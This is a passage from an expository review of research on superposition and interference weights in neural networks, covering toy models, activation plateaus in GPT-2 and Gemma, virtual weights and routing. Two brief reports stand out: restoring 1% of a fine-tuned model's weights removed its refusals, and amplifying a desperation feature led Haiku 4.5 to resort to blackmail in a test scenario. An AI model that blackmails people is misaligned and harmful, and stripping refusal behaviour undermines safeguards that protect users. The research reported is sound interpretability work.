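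*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a different construction that removes the error completely at each stage, so any number of stages can be chained. Where each input affects only a few outputs, the construction routes the inputs to overlapping groups of neurons, each group reserved for one output, and these groups compute the ANDs. Shi and colleagues mention later work that found signs of this routing in small trained networks. The exact result covers inputs with at most two active features. For k active features, the resources required grow by a further factor of order k 2^k log d, which is far too large for the dozens of features that seem to be active in language models.

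### Why computing needs more width than storing

If the number of active features is fixed, a width proportional to log N is enough to store N features. Adler and Shavit prove that computing N features requires a width of at least order √(N log N). If N rises from a million to a trillion, the width sufficient for storage doubles, while the lower bound for computation rises by a factor of about 1,400.

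The argument counts bits and does not involve interference. Suppose a network of fixed shape must be able to compute N given ANDs in any order, with the order determined only by its weights. There are N! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log_2(N!) bits, which is roughly N log_2 N. For N equal to a million, log_2(N!) is about 18.5 million bits. A layer of width m has m² weights, so with one layer and 8 bits per weight, m must be at least about 1,500. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make mistakes on a fraction of the inputs. Their construction needs about √N log N neurons, which is close to the bound.

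The bound applies to a family of tasks as a whole, not to every task in it, so it does not contradict the construction for all pairwise ANDs. That construction computes about d²/2 outputs from d features, so a width of √d is only about the fourth root of the number of outputs. But the task is always the same, so the weights need not record which outputs were chosen. A trained language model presumably has to store many arbitrary facts about which features lead to which others, so the counting argument is relevant to it, though nobody knows how many such facts it has to store.

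### The dispute over trained toy networks

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show whether training finds them. In an early example from Elhage and colleagues, a network learned to output the absolute value of each of its features with fewer neurons than features. In one pattern they traced, an active feature wrongly excites the output for another feature, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

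Braun and colleagues trained a more recent toy network, with 50 neurons, to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083 per active input, and the trained network had a lower error. This looked like evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons, but the result was disputed.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network passed its inputs through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. They showed that this made the task equivalent to learning

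ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes a little of every input into the targets of the others. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, which suggests that the network had learned to reproduce the mixing. They could not fully account for the trained network's error, however.

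Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed the training objective. With squared error, the network again learned only half the functions, but with the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. For two features, neglecting one might give errors of 1 and 0, for which the average square and the average fourth power are both 0.5. Spreading the error might give 0.75 on each, which raises the average square to 0.56 but lowers the average fourth power to 0.32, so only the fourth power favours spreading the error over neglecting a feature.

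In the new network, each feature activates five to seven neurons, and ten to twelve features share each neuron. The output weights are nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the largest output was then that of the other feature. Ignoring half the features would give a loss about 28 times as high. Shi and colleagues report that the outputs are systematically too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1. As with a negative bias, this weakens the true signals but reduces interference on the inactive outputs.

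This is strong evidence for shared computation in one small network with an unusual loss. The network has a single hidden layer and no error correction, so it can't be used to test the claims about depth. Other learned solutions need not resemble the theoretical ones. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy network trained on all pairwise ANDs learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in the constructions above.

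### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

If language models correct errors between layers, small disturbances of a state should barely change the output, and disturbances along a feature direction should change it more than others of the same size. Stefan Heimersheim tested both predictions on GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). He ran the model on ten-token texts, altered the last token's state near the start of the network, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

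In one experiment, rotating a real state towards a random direction without changing its length barely changed the predictions until the angle reached about 40 degrees. This flat stretch was named an activation plateau. When the rotation started from artificial states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Error correction would explain this if a random disturbance adds a little to very many features and each addition is small enough for the network to suppress.

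To test the second prediction, he rotated real states towards other real states, assuming that this changes fewer features by larger amounts. The plateau ended earlier than it did with random directions. He later lost confidence in this comparison, because follow-up work suggested that the choice of random baseline might account for most of the difference.

A reader of the report raised the more basic objection that neither result requires superposition. A model that works well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its outputs should be stable around real states, but it has no reason to be stable around artificial states that never occur. And if the model reads information along certain directions, disturbances along those directions will affect its outputs more than random ones, which are nearly orthogonal to all of them. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not distinguish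 superposition from its absence. He replied that the objection explains why stability is useful but not how the network achieves it, and that some mechanism, such as a threshold, still has to suppress the disturbance.

### The 2026 test with mixed directions

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a stricter test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, comparing candidate feature directions with mixtures of those directions. If each feature has its own threshold, a disturbance split between two features should have to be larger than a disturbance to one feature before it has an effect.

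Their main model was Gemma-2-9B. They took 30 five-token texts, rotated the state of the last token at layer 2, and measured how far the state moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau ends at the angle where this distance, as a median over the texts, passes a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two largest responses. To describe the mixtures, let a and b be the amounts of the two directions in the disturbance at that point, each divided by the amount needed when that direction is used alone. The researchers fitted the exponent q (their p) in

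a^q + b^q = 1.

At q = 2, the points form a quarter circle, and a mixture takes effect at the same rescaled size as either direction alone. At a higher q, mixtures have to be larger, by a factor of 2^(1/2 - 1/q) for an equal mixture. This factor rises towards √2 as q grows, and at that limit each direction has a completely independent threshold.

The exponent matters for superposition because q = 2 makes the response depend on a sum of squared dot products, which cannot single out more than m directions. In the triangle, for example, the squared dot products of a vector with the three feature directions add up to 1.5 times the vector's squared length, whichever way the vector points.

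They tested three kinds of candidate feature directions and three kinds of control:

| Directions | Mean q | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for 33 concepts and languages | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Decoder directions of frequently active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Principal directions of the states | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
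| Average differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The randomly paired differences are the most useful control. The researchers computed them as they did the concept directions, from 30 pairs of real states, but these pairs shared no concept. This largely removes the concern about baselines that undermined the 2024 comparison. The result for concept directions also held in five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and with other layers, thresholds, texts and measures of the response. The mean exponents were between 2.24 and 2.63.

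The effect is small, since at q = 2.3, close to the median for concept directions, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their candidates are imperfect copies of the true features, which would pull the exponent towards 2. When they rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the exponent did fall steadily to about 2. In a toy network with known features and built-in error correction, the true directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The explanation is plausible, but the toy network has two layers and an activation function unlike those of language models, so the similar exponents are only weak evidence for it.

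The 2026 design answers part of the earlier objection. General stability around real states would not explain why concept directions differ from their own mixtures when randomly paired differences do not. The network seems to treat the concept directions in a special, nonlinear way. But a network without superposition could do the same if it stored two features along orthogonal directions and gave each its own threshold. An equal mixture would then have to be √2 times as large to reach the thresholds, and q would be very high. Because q = 2 cannot single out more than m directions, a higher q is necessary for superposition with this kind of correction, but it is not enough to establish it. The test used 33 concept directions in a state with thousands of dimensions. Finding the effect for more directions than dimensions would be much stronger evidence of superposition.

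Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the plateaus might come from general learned robustness, or from later layers moving disturbed states back towards the region where real states lie. A direction with a high exponent is not necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions that maximise the exponent and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

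## Overlaps as connections between features

When two feature directions overlap and the readout is tied, activity in one feature changes the value read out for the other. On the routing interpretation, the network uses some of these overlaps to carry activity from one feature to another, just as it computes using weights that make one neuron respond to another. The discussion so far has treated this effect as a disturbance that the network has to remove.

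### The toy model as a circuit

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues computes ReLU(W^T W x + b), which one can describe as storing d features in m dimensions and reading them back. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe the same network as a circuit whose task is to connect each feature to its own output and to no other. With enough room, the network could do this with a d-by-d table of weights that has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. But every signal has to pass through m dimensions, so the table it actually has is

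U = W^T W,

which has rank at most m.

The entry U_ij is a virtual weight, the effective connection from feature j to output i found by multiplying the matrices on the path between them. No single parameter stores U_ij, but raising feature j by 1 raises the input to output i by U_ij, as an ordinary weight of that size would. The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps, so every overlap in this network is a connection. The triangle of directions at 120 degrees has three wanted connections of 1 and six unwanted ones of -1/2.

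The virtual weight from feature j in one layer to feature i in a later layer is v_i · w_j, where v_i is the later layer's readout vector for feature i. This equals the overlap w_i · w_j only if the readout is tied. For example, in the SAEs that Costa and Tolooshams trained with separate encoder weights, features that often occurred together had overlapping decoder directions, but the encoder barely responded to this overlap, so it did little to connect the features.

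### Two definitions of an interference weight

If features share dimensions, the weights between them must also share parameters, and some virtual weights exist only because of this sharing. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights and propose two definitions.

The first compares the network with a larger one that has room for a separate weight between every pair of features. Training that larger network would give the ideal weights, and the interference is whatever has to be added to them to get the observed ones:

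observed weight = ideal weight + interference weight.

The second definition is based on how each virtual weight affects the loss, the quantity that training reduces. This effect is the change in loss when U_ij is set to zero and every other entry is left unchanged. A weight is an interference weight if removing it lowers the loss or does not change it.

In the triangle, the definitions agree. The ideal weight between two different features is 0, so the whole of each -1/2 is interference. Removing the connection from feature 2 to output 1 can only help. If feature 1 is inactive, nothing changes, because its reading is zero or negative with or without the connection and the ReLU returns 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the reading of feature 1 rises from 1/2 to its correct value of 1.

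The two definitions give different results when a useful weight has the wrong size. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed one is 0.7. Under the first definition, the difference of -0.3 is interference, but under the second, the entire 0.7 is useful because the loss rises without it. Olah and colleagues also doubt that weights in superposition always add up as the first definition suggests. In their example, a network must multiply each of two features by two. If it stores them in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both, although the sum of two separate weights would be 4.

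### Why large weights can be useless

If interference weights were small, one could ignore all weights below some cutoff. Olah and colleagues first trained a toy model in which this more or less works. It had 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2% of the time, and they stopped training early because the result looked more like what they had seen in a language model.

They then trained a second copy from a different random seed and plotted the virtual weights of the two models against each other. The connections from features to themselves were clearly positive in both. The other weights were unrelated across the models, so a large overlap between two features in one model did not predict their overlap in the other. When they trained the models for longer, the useful weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more regular but still did not match.

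This is what one would expect if the task determines which connections are useful and the random initialization determines which features end up near each other. It also counts against the routing interpretation, because a connection needed for the task should appear in every copy. However, the experiment could hardly have detected routing, because its features were independent and there was no useful information to pass between them.

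A variant in their appendix is more informative. It had two sets of 100 features, and on each input only one set was in play, with two of its features active. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and they included very large negative ones. So the strongest connections in the model joined features that were never active together. The network can afford these overlaps because the ReLU removes what they add to the reading of an absent feature. (At most, a large negative weight might help to cancel positive interference on the same output.)

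To get a case where size fails, Olah and colleagues gave the network a harder target than the identity:

y = ReLU(Ax + v).

Here A is a random matrix whose entries are mostly zero, and every entry of v is -0.1. Because A need not be symmetric, the model used separate matrices to write into and read out of the shared space. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions, with the features divided into 8 blocks. Features were connected only within a block, and a tenth of the possible connections were present. After training, the useful and useless weights had similar ranges of sizes.

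A rough calculation shows why. The target has about 205 nonzero connections, and if their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 100 exceed 0.5. The other 16,000 or so should be zero, but if the network's vectors were random unit vectors, interference would give these connections a typical size of 1/√16, or 0.25, and about 370 would exceed 0.5 by chance. A cutoff at 0.5 would then miss half of the useful connections and let through more than three useless ones for each useful one.

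This example shows that size can fail, but it doesn't show that size usually fails. Olah and colleagues report that they tried many choices of A that gave uninteresting results, and that the pattern disappeared when they trained the model to convergence. About 38 of the 128 features are also active on a typical input, which is far from sparse.

They also tried substitutes for the loss test that need less compute. This matters because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, so with 10 million features there are 100 trillion pairs to test. One substitute is the average effect of a weight on its target, another multiplies this by the importance of the target, and a third counts how often the weight has any effect. Compared with the true effects on the loss, the results were much more promising when a missed weight counted in proportion to its effect than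 when all missed weights counted equally.

### A language model with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the loss test to a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model has a single layer, a 256-dimensional state, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. To deal with polysemantic neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single state.

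The model has four attention heads, which are the parts that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has its own virtual weights, both for what it copies and for how strongly one token attends to another. Multiplying out the sizes of the model's parts gives six families of connection:

| From | To | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or its position | Scores of the next token | 21 |
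| Current token or its position | Transcoder features | 21 |
| Transcoder features | Scores of the next token | 17 |
| Earlier tokens, through attention | Scores of the next token | 84 |
| Earlier tokens, through attention | Transcoder features | 84 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention between them | 105 |

That is about 331 million connections, more than a hundred times the number of parameters, so they cannot be independent of each other. For example, only 2.1 million parameters determine the 16.8 million direct connections between 4,096 current tokens and 4,096 next tokens.

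In the main example, the model has read the word ACETYLCHOLINE as far as "IN" and correctly predicts "E", although none of the three main paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path "ely", and the path through the neurons "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high. Similarly, in the work of Gurnee and colleagues, "social security" stood out only in the sum of several shared neurons.

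The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. As far as Turner and colleagues know, this is the first time anyone has identified a particular interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so this example also avoids the usual doubt about whether an SAE or transcoder has found the right features.

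### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all possible next tokens on one input, and p the model's probabilities for those tokens. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p is the variance of the amounts under the probabilities p, and E is the average over inputs. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

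For a weight w that goes directly to the score of token j, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 - p_j)],

where s is the activity of the source. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never plausible. Take s = 1. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. A weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045, about 180 times less.

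Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Removing the weight lowers the score of token j by sw, which changes the loss by

ln(1 - p_j(1 - e^(-sw))) + sw if j is the correct next token,

and by the logarithm alone if it is not. With s = 1, w = 1 and p_j = 0.2, removal costs 0.865 when j is correct and gains 0.135 when it is not. The weight therefore helps overall only if token j follows the source on more than 13.5% of such occasions. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive and its target never follows, so it does harm every time it has any effect.

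The weight from "IN" to "utions" does very little harm, though. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" fell far down the list, and the top entries were plausible upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

Sorting a feature's weights by effectiveness is not always necessary, and it does not always separate the helpful weights from the harmful ones. A transcoder feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, mainly French, but its largest weights were to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down the list but still left harmful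 weights among the helpful ones.

### How much of the model is interference

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights drawn from all levels of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, since training reduces the loss much more by correcting a harmful weight with a large effect than by correcting one whose effect rarely reaches the output.

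They then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective. The test loss of the original model was 3.38 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first hurt performance far more. With only 1% of the weights left, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly.

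The remainder is still very large. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these are so close to zero that their sign could be due to chance, but those statistically distinguishable from zero still made up tens of percent. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require about 2.4% of all the weights, or 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters in the model they are meant to explain.

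The connections are hard to read for reasons besides interference. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units. For example, if the model has learned that upper-case tokens tend to follow upper-case tokens, and there are a thousand upper-case tokens, that single rule appears as a million helpful weights. A better choice of features might show it as one weight. They also note that some of their transcoder features are polysemantic, and that the attention heads probably are too.

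One small model is enough to show that large, harmful virtual weights exist after ordinary training on text, but not how common they are in larger models. The 70% figure is the share of connections among these particular units, and a different transcoder would give another figure. The model also has no normalisation, and its training loss was still falling when training stopped, which matters because the toy results changed with longer training. Models with many layers have more places where interference can arise and more opportunities to remove it. Turner and colleagues mention that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the source and target features of many virtual weights were never active together across millions of tokens. They had previously suggested, without further evidence, that these were interference weights.

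### Why a fixed overlap cannot select

A virtual weight is constant. If the weight from feature j to feature i is 0.3, feature j adds 0.3 f_j to the reading of feature i, whatever the rest of the text contains. Routing usually means sending the same information to different places in different contexts, which an overlap cannot do alone. Three other parts of a network can.

A threshold can determine whether a connection between features affects the output. Suppose the output for feature i has a bias of -0.5, and feature j is active with value 1 and connects to that output with weight 0.3. Feature j alone brings the total to -0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If another feature adds 0.4, the total is 0.2 with feature j and -0.1 without it, so feature j now changes the output even though its weight is the same.

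Competing paths have a similar effect at the output, where a token's probability depends on its score relative to all other tokens' scores. "IN" always adds to the score of "utions", but the competing paths keep the probability of "utions" low.

Attention determines which of a head's connections take effect by selecting the token positions the head reads from. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) divides each head into an OV circuit, which determines what the head writes for each feature it reads, and a QK circuit, which determines which earlier tokens it reads from. An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, has fixed OV connections from seeing any token to predicting that token. Its QK circuit selects an earlier token that came right after a copy of the current one. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing and now reaches "Alan" again, the head reads from "Turing"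 and predicts it. The head also has a connection that would predict "Lovelace", but it has no effect here because the head does not attend to that token.

One of the features in the study by Turner and colleagues combines all three. It is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in program code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but the attention path supplies nearly the opposite amount for each position. The two add up to a roughly constant input, so the feature does not count tokens, as the direct weights alone might suggest. Attention also signals that the text is code, about equally for line breaks and for other white space. The other white-space tokens inhibit the feature through strongly negative direct weights, so it needs more attention input to become active on them.

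### When an overlap deserves to be called a route

These examples suggest four conditions for saying that a connection from feature j to feature i is a route that the network uses:

1. Feature j is active on inputs where feature i is active, or would be active without j.
2. A later part of the network reads feature i with a vector that also picks up the direction of feature j.
3. The effect survives thresholds and competing paths and reaches the output.
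4. The loss rises when one removes the connection and leaves the rest alone.

The first condition has to include features that "would be active" to account for inhibition. If feature j always switches feature i off, the two are never active together, so a simple count of co-activations would miss a connection that has a real effect. Turner and colleagues therefore recompute whether a transcoder feature would switch on or off without the virtual weight leading to it. Costa and Tolooshams note that most measures of interference cannot test this condition because they use only the feature directions.

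The connection from "IN" to "utions" fails the fourth condition and barely meets the third. The very large negative overlaps between the two sets of toy features fail the third condition because the ReLU removes what they pass on. The connections from the Chinese feature to Chinese characters meet all four.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. One cannot remove a single virtual weight from the network itself, because each depends on parameters it shares with many others. In the triangle, for example, removing the connection between w_1 and w_2 would mean making them orthogonal while keeping both overlaps with w_3 at -1/2. The only w_3 in the plane with those overlaps is (-1/2, -1/2), in coordinates along w_1 and w_2, and its length is 0.71 instead of 1. The test therefore uses an expanded copy of the network in which every connection is a separate number. It shows whether the connection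 helps the rest of the network as it stands, not whether training could have produced a network that didn't need it.

Removing connections one at a time also misses backup connections. If either of two connections is enough to push a feature over its threshold, removing one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Testing every combination would take 2^n runs for n connections. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid this by learning a ranking of all components together. At each training step they draw a random number k, keep approximately the k highest-ranked components, replace the others with their values from a different input, and adjust the ranking to preserve the original answer. Their method came first on a public benchmark for locating circuits. The method ranked units such as attention heads, neurons, SAE latents and the links between large components.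 They also applied it to the weights that fine-tuning had changed in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and found that restoring 1% of the model's weights to their earlier values was enough to stop it from refusing requests.

There is some evidence that virtual weights predict what features do in large models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are both active when a model answers that grass is green, with similar-looking examples and output tokens. Suppressing one of them changed the answer to red, and suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers ranked each feature's outgoing virtual weights by a score that also accounts for co-activation. The feature that changed the answer connected to colour names and to a feature for saying "green", while the one without effect connected mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal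 value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They repeated this with ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer. A language model ranked the features in each group, where a score of 0 meant a perfect ranking and 0.5 meant guessing. Given examples of text that activated the features, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the weighted connections brought the score to 0.381, and adding the directly promoted tokens as well brought it to 0.355. The improvement was modest and the test was small. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes a related approach. It predicts the role of SAE features from weights alone, then checks the predictions by removing features.

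None of this shows that the network uses the overlaps it was forced into. In the first toy model, every connection between different features is a by-product of having too few dimensions. A helpful virtual weight in a language model may be one the model would have learned however many dimensions it had, which would make it an ordinary connection that happens to pass through a shared space. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes something similar in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, where early layers pass information to later ones through small subspaces identifiable from the weights. These channels don't require features to overlap. The idea that overlaps route information is more plausible for features that tend to occur together, because their overlap can then move a feature's readout towards the right value.

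### A part built to route

Some researchers add a part to the network whose purpose is to select by context. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, gives each attention head four learned directions d_1 to d_4 of length one, and a small extra network, the router, that reads the average state over the whole text. For each direction, the router produces a number r_k between 0 and 1. The head's output o then becomes

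o' = o - Σ_k r_k (o · d_k) d_k.

Setting r_k = 0 leaves the component along d_k unchanged, and setting r_k = 1 removes it from the output. If a head's output has a component of 3 along d_1 and the router sets r_1 to 0.5, a component of 1.5 remains (assuming the other directions are orthogonal to d_1). The directions stay the same for every input, and only the r_k change. The router therefore selects by suppressing activity and does not send anything along an overlap.

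Taylor trained a 433-million-parameter model with this router, and the model came to depend on it. When he set all the r_k to zero, the score for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" fell from 4.73 to -6.21, and accuracy at continuing repeated sequences fell from 93.4% to zero. By contrast, removing the three heads most important for continuing repeated sequences only lowered accuracy to 92.5%. Any model trained with a router will come to rely on it to some degree, so we can infer little about ordinary transformers from these figures.

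Taylor proposes that the router helps by removing interference between domains, for instance by suppressing features for prose when the text is mathematics. The results for single layers do not fit this well. Routing varied most between kinds of text in the first layer, yet switching it off there slightly improved the model, lowering its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 15.0 to 14.1. In the layer where routing varied least, switching it off raised perplexity to 57.6. Most of the benefit seems to come from suppressing much the same things on every input, such as punctuation and articles. The routed model's perplexity was 31% to 56% lower than that of a model without a router, but it did worse on six of seven multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly by margins within the statistical error. Each model was trained only once.

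### Whether interference weights matter for alignment

Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying alignment, which is whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended. Training did not select these weights for anything, so they should reveal little about what the model has learned to do. But the weights are still real, and one hypothesis is that they help make models vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Researchers studying that vulnerability would have to include them.

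They say that they are not fully convinced of this view and that it needs serious scrutiny. They allow that interference weights may just matter much less than the others. They present the whole note as preliminary.

The later measurements support the weaker version. In Turner and colleagues' random sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. In a practical example from the work on co-activation, Anthropic's researchers examined several features related to desperation. They found one whose weighted connections led to features for acting on desperation, while the others led to features for talking about it. Of these features, only that one made the model Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario when increased.

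But these are averages over ordinary text. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is nearly harmless because other paths outweigh it on the inputs that occur in the training data, but they may not on an unusual input. A safety case has to cover unusual inputs too, particularly if someone may be looking for them. If interference weights matter there, it will be much harder to describe a model by its connections in general. Olah and colleagues suggest that whether such a description is possible at all may depend on this. They and their colleagues had turned to tracing circuits on one input at a time mainly to avoid interference weights.

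## Overlap that reflects relations between features

Suppose two features share a single dimension and point the same way along it, with w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2 and a tied readout. If both are active with value 1, the state is √2 and each feature reads as 1. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself, and the other half is interference. If only feature 1 is active, the state is 1/√2 and both features read as 1/2, which is too low for feature 1 and too high for feature 2.

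Whether this overlap helps depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and let q be the probability that one is active when the other is. With probability 2p(1 - q), exactly one is active and the two readings have a total squared error of 1/2, so the expected error is p(1 - q). If the features instead point in opposite directions and a ReLU follows the readout, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is 2pq. Pointing the same way therefore gives a lower expected error when q is above 1/3. At q = 0.8, the expected errors are 0.2p for the same direction and 1.6p for opposite directions. At q = 0.01, they are 0.99p and 0.02p.

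Even when q is high, sharing a direction loses information because the state contains only the sum of the two values. When only one feature is active, no decoder can determine which one it is.

### When interference adds to the signal

Prieto and colleagues study this effect in autoencoders with a tied readout, where the reading of feature i is

ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + I_i + b_i).

Here I_i is the interference and b_i is a bias. If features are sparse and uncorrelated, I_i behaves like noise. |w_i|² must then be close to 1 to preserve the signal, and the bias must be negative to remove the noise. In the opening example, |w_i|² is only 1/2, and the rest of the reading comes from interference.

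The condition for this to work is easiest to see without the ReLU. The best W^T W is then a projector onto the m directions in which the feature values vary most, which means that it keeps the part of f along those directions and removes everything else. If the feature values vary in no other direction, the reconstruction is exact, and

I_i = (1 - |w_i|²) f_i.

The interference is now proportional to the feature's own value, so the contributions from the other features cancel when the feature is inactive. For example, twelve month features could have directions of length 1/√6, spaced 30 degrees apart in a plane. If their values, measured from their averages, always follow a cosine wave around the year, every month's reading is correct, although only a sixth of it comes from the month itself.

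Real data fit into m directions only approximately. The leftover variation causes errors, including false readings of absent features. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress many of these false readings, so one network can use helpful interference and filter out harmful interference, even for the same feature.

Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. If each of the d features has a direction of length about one, the squared weights add up to about d, whereas for a projector onto m dimensions they add up to m. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, therefore favours constructive interference, particularly in narrow layers. The comparison is only fair if the projector reconstructs the data well, which requires strongly correlated features.

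Elhage and colleagues had also tried correlated pairs of features. As Prieto and colleagues point out, every direction of variation in those data mattered, so keeping only the directions with the most variation would have merged each pair into one point, as in the opening example.

To see when a network switches between the two methods, Prieto and colleagues made a small dataset of twelve binary features. For each sample, they drew a noisy position on a circle, and features near that position were more likely to be active. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear one did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

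### Wikipedia words as features

In their main experiment, Bag-of-Words Superposition, the features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's value is 1 if it appears there and 0 if not. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on 1.6 million samples. The features are correlated as they are in real text, but the researchers know every feature and its direction, which nobody does for a language model.

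Interference from other active words can make a word's reading more accurate. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members each have an R² near zero when active alone, but above 0.5 in real text. In 81% of the held-out samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reading. "Christmas" reads as 0.2 alone, and words such as "December" bring it closer to 1, again in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of pressure, the other words help in every sample that contains it.

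The same related words often appear without "Beatles", and the ReLU and negative bias then suppress the false reading of "Beatles". But the bias also weakens the reading of "Christmas" when it appears in an unusual context. The circular arrangement of the months also helps limit false readings. "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", but when all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel.

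This is direct evidence that a trained network can benefit from overlaps, and the connection from "December" to "Christmas" comes close to passing the previous section's tests for a route. But the network can also lower its reconstruction error on this task by guessing well. If a word has an R² near zero when active alone, the network hardly stores it and mostly infers it from its neighbours. This inference would work poorly for detecting an unexpected word, such as a mention of the Beatles in an unrelated text.

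Constructive interference also doesn't account for most of the words. Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. In a network with 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent of the 10,000 words were in linear superposition, 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, and the remaining words, more than half, were in neither group.

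The twelve months were in linear superposition, with an R² of 0.98 and no two months orthogonal. The lack of orthogonality shows little, because two directions in a trained network are almost never exactly orthogonal. In wider networks, the months, which are frequent words, became nearly orthogonal, while Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. We therefore can't tell from the R² alone how much the months help each other's readings.

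The word directions also form clusters by meaning. A two-dimensional map of the 200-dimensional directions showed separate groups for verbs, names and sports, among others, with smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology within the science words. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. These are judgements by eye, though two other mapping methods gave similar pictures.

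Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed clusters. When capacity is limited, the network can place a rare word among related words because they share directions, yet fail to record whether that word is present. A feature's position can therefore be meaningful even when the network cannot read the feature.

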